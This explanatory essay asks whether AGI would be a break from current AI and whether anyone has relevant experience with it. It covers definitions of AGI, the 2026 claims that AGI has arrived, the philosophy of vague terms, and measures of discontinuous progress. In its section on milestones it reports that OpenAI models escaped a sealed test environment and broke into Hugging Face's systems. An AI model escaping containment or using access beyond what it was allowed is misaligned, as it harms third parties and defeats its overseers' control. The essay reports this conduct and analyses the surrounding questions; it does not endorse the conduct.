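# Is AGI a discontinuous leap from current AI, and does anyone have relevant experience with it?

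## The argument that nobody has experience with AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers, executives and politicians disagree about when it will come, how dangerous it would be and what to do beforehand. These disagreements often become disputes about who is qualified to speak. One common answer is that nobody is, because AGI does not exist and so nobody can have worked with it. The strength of that argument depends largely on whether AGI would be a sharp break from the AI that people already build and use or one more step along the same path.

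### Narrow AI, frontier models and AGI

A narrow AI system, such as a chess program or a spam filter, can do only one task or a small family of tasks, though it may do them better than any person. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an AI Myths essay that disputes the claim in its title, counts the pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligence because it beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Engineers have decades of experience with narrow systems.

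A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model when it was released in March 2023 but is not one now. Developers build a frontier model by training a large neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, not on hand-written rules for each task) on vast amounts of text and other data, then training it further to follow instructions. The same model can draft a contract, translate it and write the software that files it, so "narrow" no longer fits. Engineers learned most of what they know first-hand about general-purpose AI from frontier models and their immediate predecessors.

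AGI would be more general still, though definitions differ on how general it must be. The Conversation's *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* describes it as AI that "can tackle any intellectual task a human can". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that it match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and say they have no very precise definition in mind. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the term dates from 1997, and its first users meant it to contrast with "expert systems", the rule-based programs that then dominated AI research.

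### The argument in premises

The argument seems to have no canonical statement. It appears mostly as a sentence or two in online discussion, and in part in scholarly work. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. AGI does not exist.
2. Direct experience of a thing requires that the thing exist.
3. So nobody has direct experience with AGI. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Only direct experience is relevant experience.
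5. So nobody has relevant experience with AGI. (From 3 and 4.)

The closest published version of this argument concerns human extinction caused by AI. A participant in the Physics Forums thread *Is AI Overhyped?* wrote of "so-called experts" on the subject "because there are simply none". The participant reasoned that nobody can study such a catastrophe because it has never happened. That inference is premise 4, which people rarely endorse so openly.

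If AGI does not yet exist, steps 1 to 3 are nearly trivial. Some people claim that a current system already qualifies as AGI, and on their definition the argument fails at its first premise. Step 3 is also false if "experience with AGI" includes experience of trying to build it. Ben Goertzel has long experience of that kind. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he describes the essay as a response "from the Front Lines of AGI Development" and recalls that his company Webmind was explicitly trying to build AGI in 2000. But step 3 concerns only experience with an AGI itself, which this work has not given him.

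The argument depends on premise 4. Direct experience of a thing comes from building, running or studying it, and adjacent experience comes from doing the same with something that resembles it in relevant respects. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that adjacent experience has no value, which is hard to believe. The Physics Forums participant abandons it in the same post, conceding that people can safely predict the death of the sun, which nobody has witnessed either. Employers also reject it. When Google DeepMind advertised for a "post-AGI" research scientist, a reader quoted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* could think of only one qualified candidate, the hero of the *Terminator* films. DeepMind presumably expected to find others and to judge them on their work with something other than AGI.

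### The first crew of a new aircraft

A more ordinary case is the first crew to fly a new type of aircraft. In February 1969 the test pilot Jack Waddell and two colleagues made the first flight of the Boeing 747. Nobody had flown a 747 before, but contrary to premise 4, the crew had relevant experience. Boeing picked test pilots because most of what a pilot knows about stalls, engines and crosswinds holds for any large jet. Boeing also had some idea of where that knowledge would be insufficient. The 747's cockpit sat much higher above the ground than those of earlier airliners, so the company mounted a mock cockpit on a truck and had pilots practise taxiing from that height.

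Adjacent experience has also failed in aviation. De Havilland had been making aircraft for almost thirty years when it first flew the Comet, the first jet airliner, and it tested the pressurised cabin before airlines carried passengers in it. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air. Investigators traced the losses to metal fatigue in the cabin, which set in far sooner than the company's tests had suggested. Nearly everything else de Havilland knew about aircraft still held for the Comet. The failure came from a difference between the Comet and earlier aircraft that the designers thought they had accounted for.

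Both cases count against premise 4 as a general rule, and the Comet suggests a defensible replacement, which is that experience with one thing is relevant to another to the extent that the two are alike in the respects that bear on the question. To get from there to conclusion 5, a speaker has to add that AGI would differ from frontier models in those respects, and the absence of AGI does not establish that. The relevance of experience may also vary with the question. Someone could probably learn a good deal from today's data centres about how much electricity an AGI would draw, but might learn much less, or something misleading, from today's models about whether it would resist being switched off.

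People seldom state the extra claim that only direct experience is relevant, and there is some evidence that such omissions are typical of debates about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76% of cases, the supporting argument contained at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests left unstated about one in ten of their claims of present fact, a third of their claims about cause and effect, and two fifths of their definitions. "AGI does not exist" is a claim of present fact, while "only direct experience is relevant" is closer to a definition, which speakers more often leave unstated. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the language models inferred the missing premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, and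 human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers.

### Three uses of the conclusion

Speakers draw on the argument, or on something near it, for at least three purposes.

One use of the argument is to deny that people inside the AI industry have special authority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of catastrophic risk from AI, signed by many prominent researchers. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the alarm of "scientists and experts" as a reason to act. Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, think such deference goes too far. They write that because AGI is still hypothetical, even a detailed understanding of current AI is not enough to say anything about AGI with certainty. They add that insiders themselves attribute their disagreements to factors other than their understanding of AI.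 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

Fisher and Severini's remedy is to widen the circle of experts to philosophers of history and of science, epistemologists and political theorists. Their position is more careful than conclusion 5, because "not sufficient for certainty" is a much weaker claim than "not relevant". The remedy needs the weaker claim. A historian of technology has no direct experience with AGI either, only adjacent experience from her knowledge of earlier technologies, and premise 4 would rule that out along with the engineer's. Fisher and Severini also grant that some of the scientific questions, such as whether current methods can keep scaling up, are technical enough to justify deferring to specialists.

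*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a harsher version of this argument against one insider. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and later started a company whose website opens with the claim that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "is within reach". The post challenges him to name the engineering principles he has in mind. It also criticizes his answer when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how machines might learn as a teenage driver does, because he described how the teenager learns but did not really say how to build the machine. This is a fair challenge to a confident forecast, but it doesn't show that Sutskever's years of building neural networks taught him nothing relevant to AGI.

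Another reason to discount insiders does not depend on premise 4. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI and responsibility at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them. If so, insiders would lean towards optimism about the technology even if their experience were entirely relevant.

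Other speakers use the absence of AGI to dismiss concern as premature. The best-known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was chief AI scientist at Meta at the time. In 2023, in comments that TechSpot credits to the BBC, he compared questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet was invented, how to make one safe. In a fuller quotation in Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, he added that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable and that the same would happen with AI. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI said it was urgent to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something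 smarter than a house cat.

The strength of the turbojet comparison depends on the year. A LeCun slide discussed in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* uses 1920, and the ten years between then and 1930 matter. Frank Whittle applied for his turbojet patent in January 1930. Nobody had run a turbojet by then, but there was a design on paper, and an engineer who knew turbines and compressors could have said something useful about how it might fail. In 1920 there was much less to go on. In his house-cat remark, LeCun in effect concedes that a design would be enough to start from, since he asks for a design and not a working machine. He and the people he criticises therefore disagree partly about whether frontier models are an early design for AGI, which he doubts. This is again the question of how much AGI will resemble current AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in Fortune that AGI deserves serious thought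 even if it arrives much later than the companies expect, because it would be the biggest thing that has ever happened.

The third purpose is to argue that the world is unprepared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AGI since the early 2000s, and his co-author Nate Soares worry about hypothetical systems that would reason and plan far better than any person, and they want all efforts to build such systems suspended. As a Lawfare review of their work points out, they are not worried about any existing system. Yudkowsky makes the argument most plainly in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky*, a post by a user named Yitz, listed the assumptions behind the pessimists' case, including that AGI would be dangerous if people who were "not sufficiently educated" built it. Yudkowsky objected that this implied better-educated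 builders existed somewhere. He said that cautious people would not know what to do either, because "there is no known plan in which to educate them". Yitz agreed and explained that he had meant nobody was sufficiently educated yet.

Here too the participants disagreed about premise 4. One commenter could think of no complex system that people had built perfectly on the first try, and doubted that trial and error on weaker AI would reveal much about how more powerful AI behaves. Another suspected that researchers could work out how to align AI (give it goals compatible with human ones) by experimenting on systems that are fairly powerful but below human level. Both could accept that nobody has direct experience with AGI, but they differ on whether experience with weaker AI would help.

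LeCun and Yudkowsky start from the same facts: AGI does not exist, and nobody yet knows how to make it safe. LeCun concludes that the worry can wait, while Yudkowsky concludes that development must stop. Their conclusions also depend on assumptions about something other than experience. LeCun assumes that safety engineering will arrive along with the invention, as it did for jet engines, while Yudkowsky assumes that the first serious failure would leave nobody to do the engineering. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of AGI is impossible. The two agreed about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast new capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

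## Whether AGI already exists and whether it has a clear starting point

In September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, or probably had, which contradicts the argument's first premise. But people use the term to mean quite different things, and by some definitions AGI already existed in 2023.

### Three kinds of definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Much paid work is physical, and robots can do little of it, so no system of 2026 meets this definition if it is read literally. If only work done at a computer counts, the answer is less clear. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 with a long list of test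 results, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the list left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work.

How far off AGI is depends a good deal on the word "most". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives an OpenAI definition that covers all economically valuable work, which would put AGI much further off. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "economically valuable" is a value judgement because it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Which work is economically valuable can also change as AI improves. If AI made translation nearly free, translation would account for less of the economy's value, and the work that stayed valuable would tend to be whatever machines still did badly, so AI could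 keep taking over occupations for years and still not meet the definition.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines AGI by degrees. It rates a system's breadth separately from its performance, which it measures mainly against adults who have the relevant skill. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "competent" if it reaches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. The higher levels are "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). The paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the emerging level and no general system at the competent level. By this definition, a weak kind of AGI already existed in 2023. The paper treats the competent level as closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and whether any 2026 system reaches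 it is an open question. Answering it would require a representative list of tasks and skilled adults' scores on each, which the paper leaves to later work.

Some researchers think generality alone is enough for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He thinks the first large language models were barely articulate but still general, because generality doesn't depend on level of ability.

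In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the psychology of human intelligence testing, they divide this into ten abilities worth ten points each, including mathematics, visual processing and storing long-term memories. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because a model of this kind stops learning from experience once its training ends.

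Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but a zero on any one ability would cap the total at 90%. Whether models still deserve a zero for memory depends partly on what counts as memory, so two people who agree about what Astra can do could still score it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues think that workarounds, such as having a model reread long records of its earlier work, hide the gap without filling it. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls it a detail whether a system keeps memories in its network or in a written scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts, and says scratchpads have worked far better than anyone expected.

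### The claims of September 2026 and the replies

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reporters at the launch briefing asked Brockman whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He said "I think it might be about this model", though he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Earlier that year, according to R&D World, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". The AGI he expected then would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That standard is much easier to meet than the charter's definition because it leaves out all work away from a screen.

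Huang wrote on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. But he had told Lex Fridman some months earlier that AGI had already been achieved. His standard then, which R&D World describes as modest, was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He has dated AGI both to Astra and to some time before it, so he was probably not applying one fixed test. Both men also have a commercial interest in the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

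Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but "all" is a much stricter standard than "most", and Brockman had already said that AGI would be uneven, so the two may not disagree about what Astra can do. Brockman had also emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a system has to work out the rules for itself. Walsh objected that this measures one part of human intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

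Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had proposed earlier. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. To their credit, Marcus and Brundage set their test in advance, which Brockman and Huang did not do. But hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so a system could fail this test and still match most people at most things.

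*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by a research association called the AGI Society, is the most systematic comparison. It first notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950. These include the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid for. For some tests, including Turing's, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also did not credit Astra with the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI had announced that same month. A stronger internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only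 helped to formalise and check it.

The society holds that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. For much the same reason, Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI. She says there is no stable definition or measure to judge it against. If she is right, that is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who says flatly that AGI does not exist. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, are more definite in their doubts. Both told Musser that current systems still lack something essential.

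### Uneven ability and the missing date

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had at first imagined a point in time that everyone would agree was the arrival of AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said that people have their own definitions and that AGI has become "almost blurry". At the launch briefing, according to Forlini, he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces.

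AGI's starting point is unclear largely because AI's abilities are uneven, which people in the industry call jaggedness. The dates on which machines overtake the typical person at different cognitive tasks range over many decades. Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the middle of the twentieth century and still trail them at other tasks. The more widely these dates are spread, the more the choice of definition matters. Suppose the dates ran evenly from 2010 to 2050. Machines would pass half the tasks in 2030 and nine tenths of them in 2046, so two people who set the threshold for AGI at those two levels would disagree by sixteen years. If the dates ran evenly from 2029 to 2031, they would disagree by less than ten months. Giving some tasks more weight than others would also move the date.

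Opinions still range widely, as an exchange in November 2026 shows. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old.

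Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving taxis already carry customers. These are reasonable points about driving, but they don't help much with the question of AGI, because the system that helped prove the theorem is not one of the systems that drive the taxis. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

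Some of the unevenness comes from the way developers train their models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that current methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. A computer can check a proof millions of times during training, but it has no comparable way to check a wedding plan. Benchmarks probably make progress look broader than it is because they tend to leave out abilities that are hard to measure. Pachocki adds that as AI passes people on more axes, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Better tests may therefore not produce an agreed start date for AGI.

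### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Pachocki does not think the date matters much. He writes that an AI does not have to match every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the sealed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was a serious security problem for Hugging Face whether or not the models could match humans at other tasks.

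Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think the label matters little, but they draw a calmer conclusion. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that there is no capability threshold at which AI's effects on the world would suddenly jump. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test in 1945 was unmistakable and whose destructive power was available at once. General-purpose AI affects the economy only as organisations find uses for it and rearrange their work around it, which takes years or decades however good the models are. An announcement that AGI has arrived would therefore be of very little use to a business or regulator deciding what to do next. Defining AGI by its economic impact does not help, since people could then recognise it only in hindsight.

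This case seems stronger for economic effects than for danger. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so it did not depend on businesses adopting the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that it involved no AGI threshold either. But if dangerous abilities can arrive one at a time, ahead of general ones, the lack of a milestone is not reassuring. Pachocki expects jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones over the next few years if development continues on its present path, and asks for "extreme caution".

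In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet. They also write that AI progress might keep accelerating, in which case it would be more accurate to expect a series of transformative changes than a single great change when AGI arrives. On that view, too, AGI is one stretch of a continuum of machine intelligence.

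People can still create a milestone by agreement. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, thought this term had since been dropped. The panel would have given the two companies a date, but it would have been deciding where to draw the line at least as much as discovering where it was.

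### What vagueness does to the first premise

Philosophers know this kind of problem as the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. A similar series could be built for AI, because developers save many intermediate versions of a model while they train it. The series could include every saved version of every OpenAI model from GPT-2 (2019) onwards, arranged roughly by ability, and continue to some future system that beats people at every cognitive task. GPT-2 is not AGI and the last system is. Neighbours in the series are so alike that it seems absurd to call one AGI and the next one not. But if no single step turns a system that is not AGI into one that is, the last system is not AGI either, which is false.

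Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, is a well-known way to handle vague terms such as "AGI". It treats a vague sentence as true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every reasonable way, and otherwise neither. If AI systems are numbered in order of ability, a person who draws the line at system *k* counts *k* and everything above it as AGI. "Nobody has experience with AGI" is then true if *k* > *m* and false if *k* ≤ *m*, where *m* is the most capable system anybody has worked with so far. If every reasonable value of *k* is greater than *m*, the sentence is true even though "AGI" is vague. If some are greater than *m* and others are not, it is neither true nor false.

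So vagueness alone does not undermine the claim, which was true in 2019 even though the term was no more precise then. In 2026 the claim is neither true nor false only if current systems are borderline cases. The September dispute is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because some participants were using "AGI" to mean different things. Hundreds of millions of people have experience with AGI in Agüera y Arcas's sense and nobody does in Walsh's, but both answers are definite. Borderline cases arise within a single definition, as when somebody has to decide whether Astra does "most" computer work better than people or reaches the median skilled adult on "most" tasks. Astra and its closest rivals may well be borderline on definitions like these, though that is a judgement rather than a measurement.

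Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of a rival theory called epistemicism, holds that a vague term has a sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it lies. On his view, "nobody has experience with AGI" is either true or false even if Astra is a borderline case. But nobody could know which, so this does little to help a speaker who wants to use the claim as a premise. If that claim is unsettled, so is the opposite claim that somebody has experience with AGI.

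A vague boundary can still separate very different things. Night has no exact first second, but a person who had only ever been awake at noon would have no experience of it. Someone can therefore set the borderline cases aside and say that nobody has worked with a clear case of AGI, such as a system that could do any desk job as well as the best people in it, for years without supervision. That seems to be true in 2026, and it is probably what most people who use the argument mean.

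The repaired premise is sound, but under it, the distance between current systems and clear cases of AGI matters more than whether AGI already exists. That distance is hard to judge because current systems' abilities are so uneven. A system can be borderline because it is nearly good enough at every task, or because it is superhuman at half of them and poor at the rest. Current systems look more like the second kind, so engineers could know them well and still be unprepared for a system without those weaknesses.

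AI could also cross a blurred boundary quickly, just as an explosion has no exact first instant but is over in a fraction of a second. If AI systems spend a decade in the borderline region, many people will have worked with near-AGI before they meet a clear case of AGI, but if the systems cross it in a few months, hardly anyone will have had time to learn much from them.

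## What counts as a discontinuous leap

AGI has no sharp boundary, and AI might reach it gradually or in a leap. People who argue about which is likelier often mean different things by a leap. In mathematics, a quantity is discontinuous if it moves from one value to another without passing through those in between. By that standard, progress in every technology is discontinuous, because records always improve in steps. The speed record for cars, for example, stays the same until somebody builds a faster one. Researchers who study jumps in technology instead compare the size of a step with the steps before it.

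### Jumps in years of past progress

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a technological advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would lead one to expect. The size of the jump is the number of years that the same gain would have taken at the old rate:

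size of jump in years = (observed value − value expected from the trend) ÷ past progress per year

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a hypothetical example. A measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. A new development raises it to 800 instead. The jump is (800 − 610) ÷ 2, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. The formula accounts for the time that has passed by subtracting the predicted value rather than the old one. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once, the size of the jump is therefore zero.

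AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and longer ones "large". The researchers also judge whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier record is sparse or erratic, it is not very surprising when the next data point falls off the trend line.

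Computer chess is a real example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against one another and gave them Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players is used to predict how often each will win. The best program's rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of about 57 points a year. At that rate, the top rating would have been about 2992 at the end of 2008, but the leading program then, Deep Rybka 3, had 3238. The difference of about 246 points equals 4.3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

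AI Impacts first dated this jump to 2007 and put its size at a bit over five years of progress. Its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, gives 2008 and four years. The figures probably differ because the jump falls between the year-end lists of 2007 and 2008, and because the 303 points gained equal 5.3 years of progress before subtracting the year that passed. On either figure, the jump is too small for AI Impacts to count as a substantial discontinuity. The top rating then hardly moved for five years. At the end of 2013 it was 3241, slightly below the old trend, so the trend had caught up with the jump after about five years.

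### The choice of measure and trend

Some of the chess jump came from a hardware change in 2008, when the association moved its leading programs to much faster computers after years on the same type of machine. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the new hardware raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a large jump at about that time, so Deep Rybka 3 really was much better than its rivals.

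Without those 120 points, the jump shrinks from 4.3 years to 2.2. But that comparison isn't quite fair, because the trend also includes gains from better hardware. Grace estimates, from very noisy data, that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in computer chess. Removing its share from both the jump and the trend increases the jump to 5.5 years. Which of the three figures is right depends on whether the question is about chess-playing machines or chess-playing software.

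The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose the measure in the made-up case had risen from 400 to 600 over a hundred years. The later leap to 800 is a jump of 95 years if the measure had risen by the same amount each year, but 66 years if it had risen by the same percentage. AI Impacts leaves this choice to its researchers' judgement and leans towards constant percentage growth when the data are ambiguous. Grace points out that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on another. For example, as chess programs get faster, the number of positions they examine grows exponentially while their Elo ratings rise only linearly.

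Some measures make gradual progress look like a leap because a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in results. This is called a threshold effect. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. If the measure is whether a computer can do that, decades of failure ended in a single afternoon. But an earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before, and the best program on the Swedish chess rating list, which covers more ordinary computers, gained 81 rating points in 1997, well within the usual range for a year.

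Anyone can also invent a measure that is sure to jump. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, over the period when her household found the cheapest shop for it. The group tries to use measures that people care about, but it looked for cases likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common than they appear in its collection.

AI Impacts sets aside changes from zero to one because everything that starts at zero goes through one, which makes such changes common and mostly uninteresting. For example, when the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Past progress per year had been zero, so the formula divides by zero and the jump is infinite.

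The number of AGIs will also make an infinite proportional jump, from zero to one, if anyone ever builds one, and "AGI does not exist" means only that the count is still zero. It is more useful to ask whether AGI would cause a jump in some broader measure that already has a history. AI Impacts argues that a new technology with important powers normally would. For example, if AGI suddenly had some trait that transformed the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit should jump too. The group admits that it may not have properly examined measures that broad.

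### Jumps relative to inputs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes a plan for preventing severe harm from AGI that relies on "approximate continuity". This is the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs. The paper assumes nothing about how fast capabilities will rise from one year to the next.

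Capability at time *t* is *C*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*)), where *x*(*t*) is the quantity of inputs. Approximate continuity is the claim that a modest increase in inputs never produces an enormous increase in capability. This constrains *f*, but not how fast *x* can grow.

Suppose the best AI system scores 100 on some broad test, and the score rises by 10 points whenever inputs double. Inputs double once a year for the first four years. Then AI systems take over most of the research, and inputs double every month.

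| Year | Doublings of inputs during the year | Score at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 130 |
| 4 | 1 | 140 |
| 5 | 12 | 260 |

Plotted against doublings of inputs, the scores form a straight line, rising 10 points per doubling. Plotted against time, they rise three times as much in the fifth year as in the first four combined. By AI Impacts' formula, the fifth year contains a jump of (260 − 150) ÷ 10, or 11 years, which is large enough to report. But monthly tests of the same systems would show no jump of that size. The first monthly gain would be only about 11 months ahead of the trend, and under AI Impacts' rules the run of fast months would soon count as a new trend.

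This example also shows why "continuous" does not mean "slow". Progress is continuous if it passes through intermediate stages, whether each lasts ten years or a week. Slow progress can also include jumps, such as the one in computer chess in 2008 after more than two decades of steady gains.

Shah and colleagues expect that automating AI research could produce this pattern, in which progress jumps sharply over calendar time but not relative to inputs. They want to prepare for the abilities that the next few rounds of growth in inputs could plausibly bring, without having to defend against arbitrarily powerful AI. Their plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general.

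A surprise is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Reliability matters because the dangers that most concern Shah and colleagues involve complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably botch. Surprises are too frequent if developers cannot deal with them with a reasonable amount of effort, since a company can mount an emergency response occasionally but not constantly. A surprise is too general if abilities improve suddenly across the board. If only one ability improves suddenly, the model's other weaknesses will probably still stop it from completing many real tasks.

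This last tolerance looks the least secure for systems as uneven as those of 2026. If a model is superhuman at many things but held back by one weakness, such as poor long-term memory, improving its memory alone could make it much more useful, or more dangerous, at almost everything.

Approximate continuity is also hard to test, because research effort is hard to measure. If capabilities suddenly surged, a defender of the assumption could nearly always say that effort must have surged too, especially if AI systems were doing the research. Grace notes that even for a chess program written by one person, it is unclear how many hours the author worked or how many of the ideas came from other people. A real test of the assumption would require measuring effort independently of the results.

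### Slow takeoff and world output

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that takeoff is likely to be slow, meaning that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling would otherwise qualify. AI Impacts reports that he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

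An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by around 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the terms differently in his book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A six-year takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, so two people could disagree about what to call it even if they made the same predictions.

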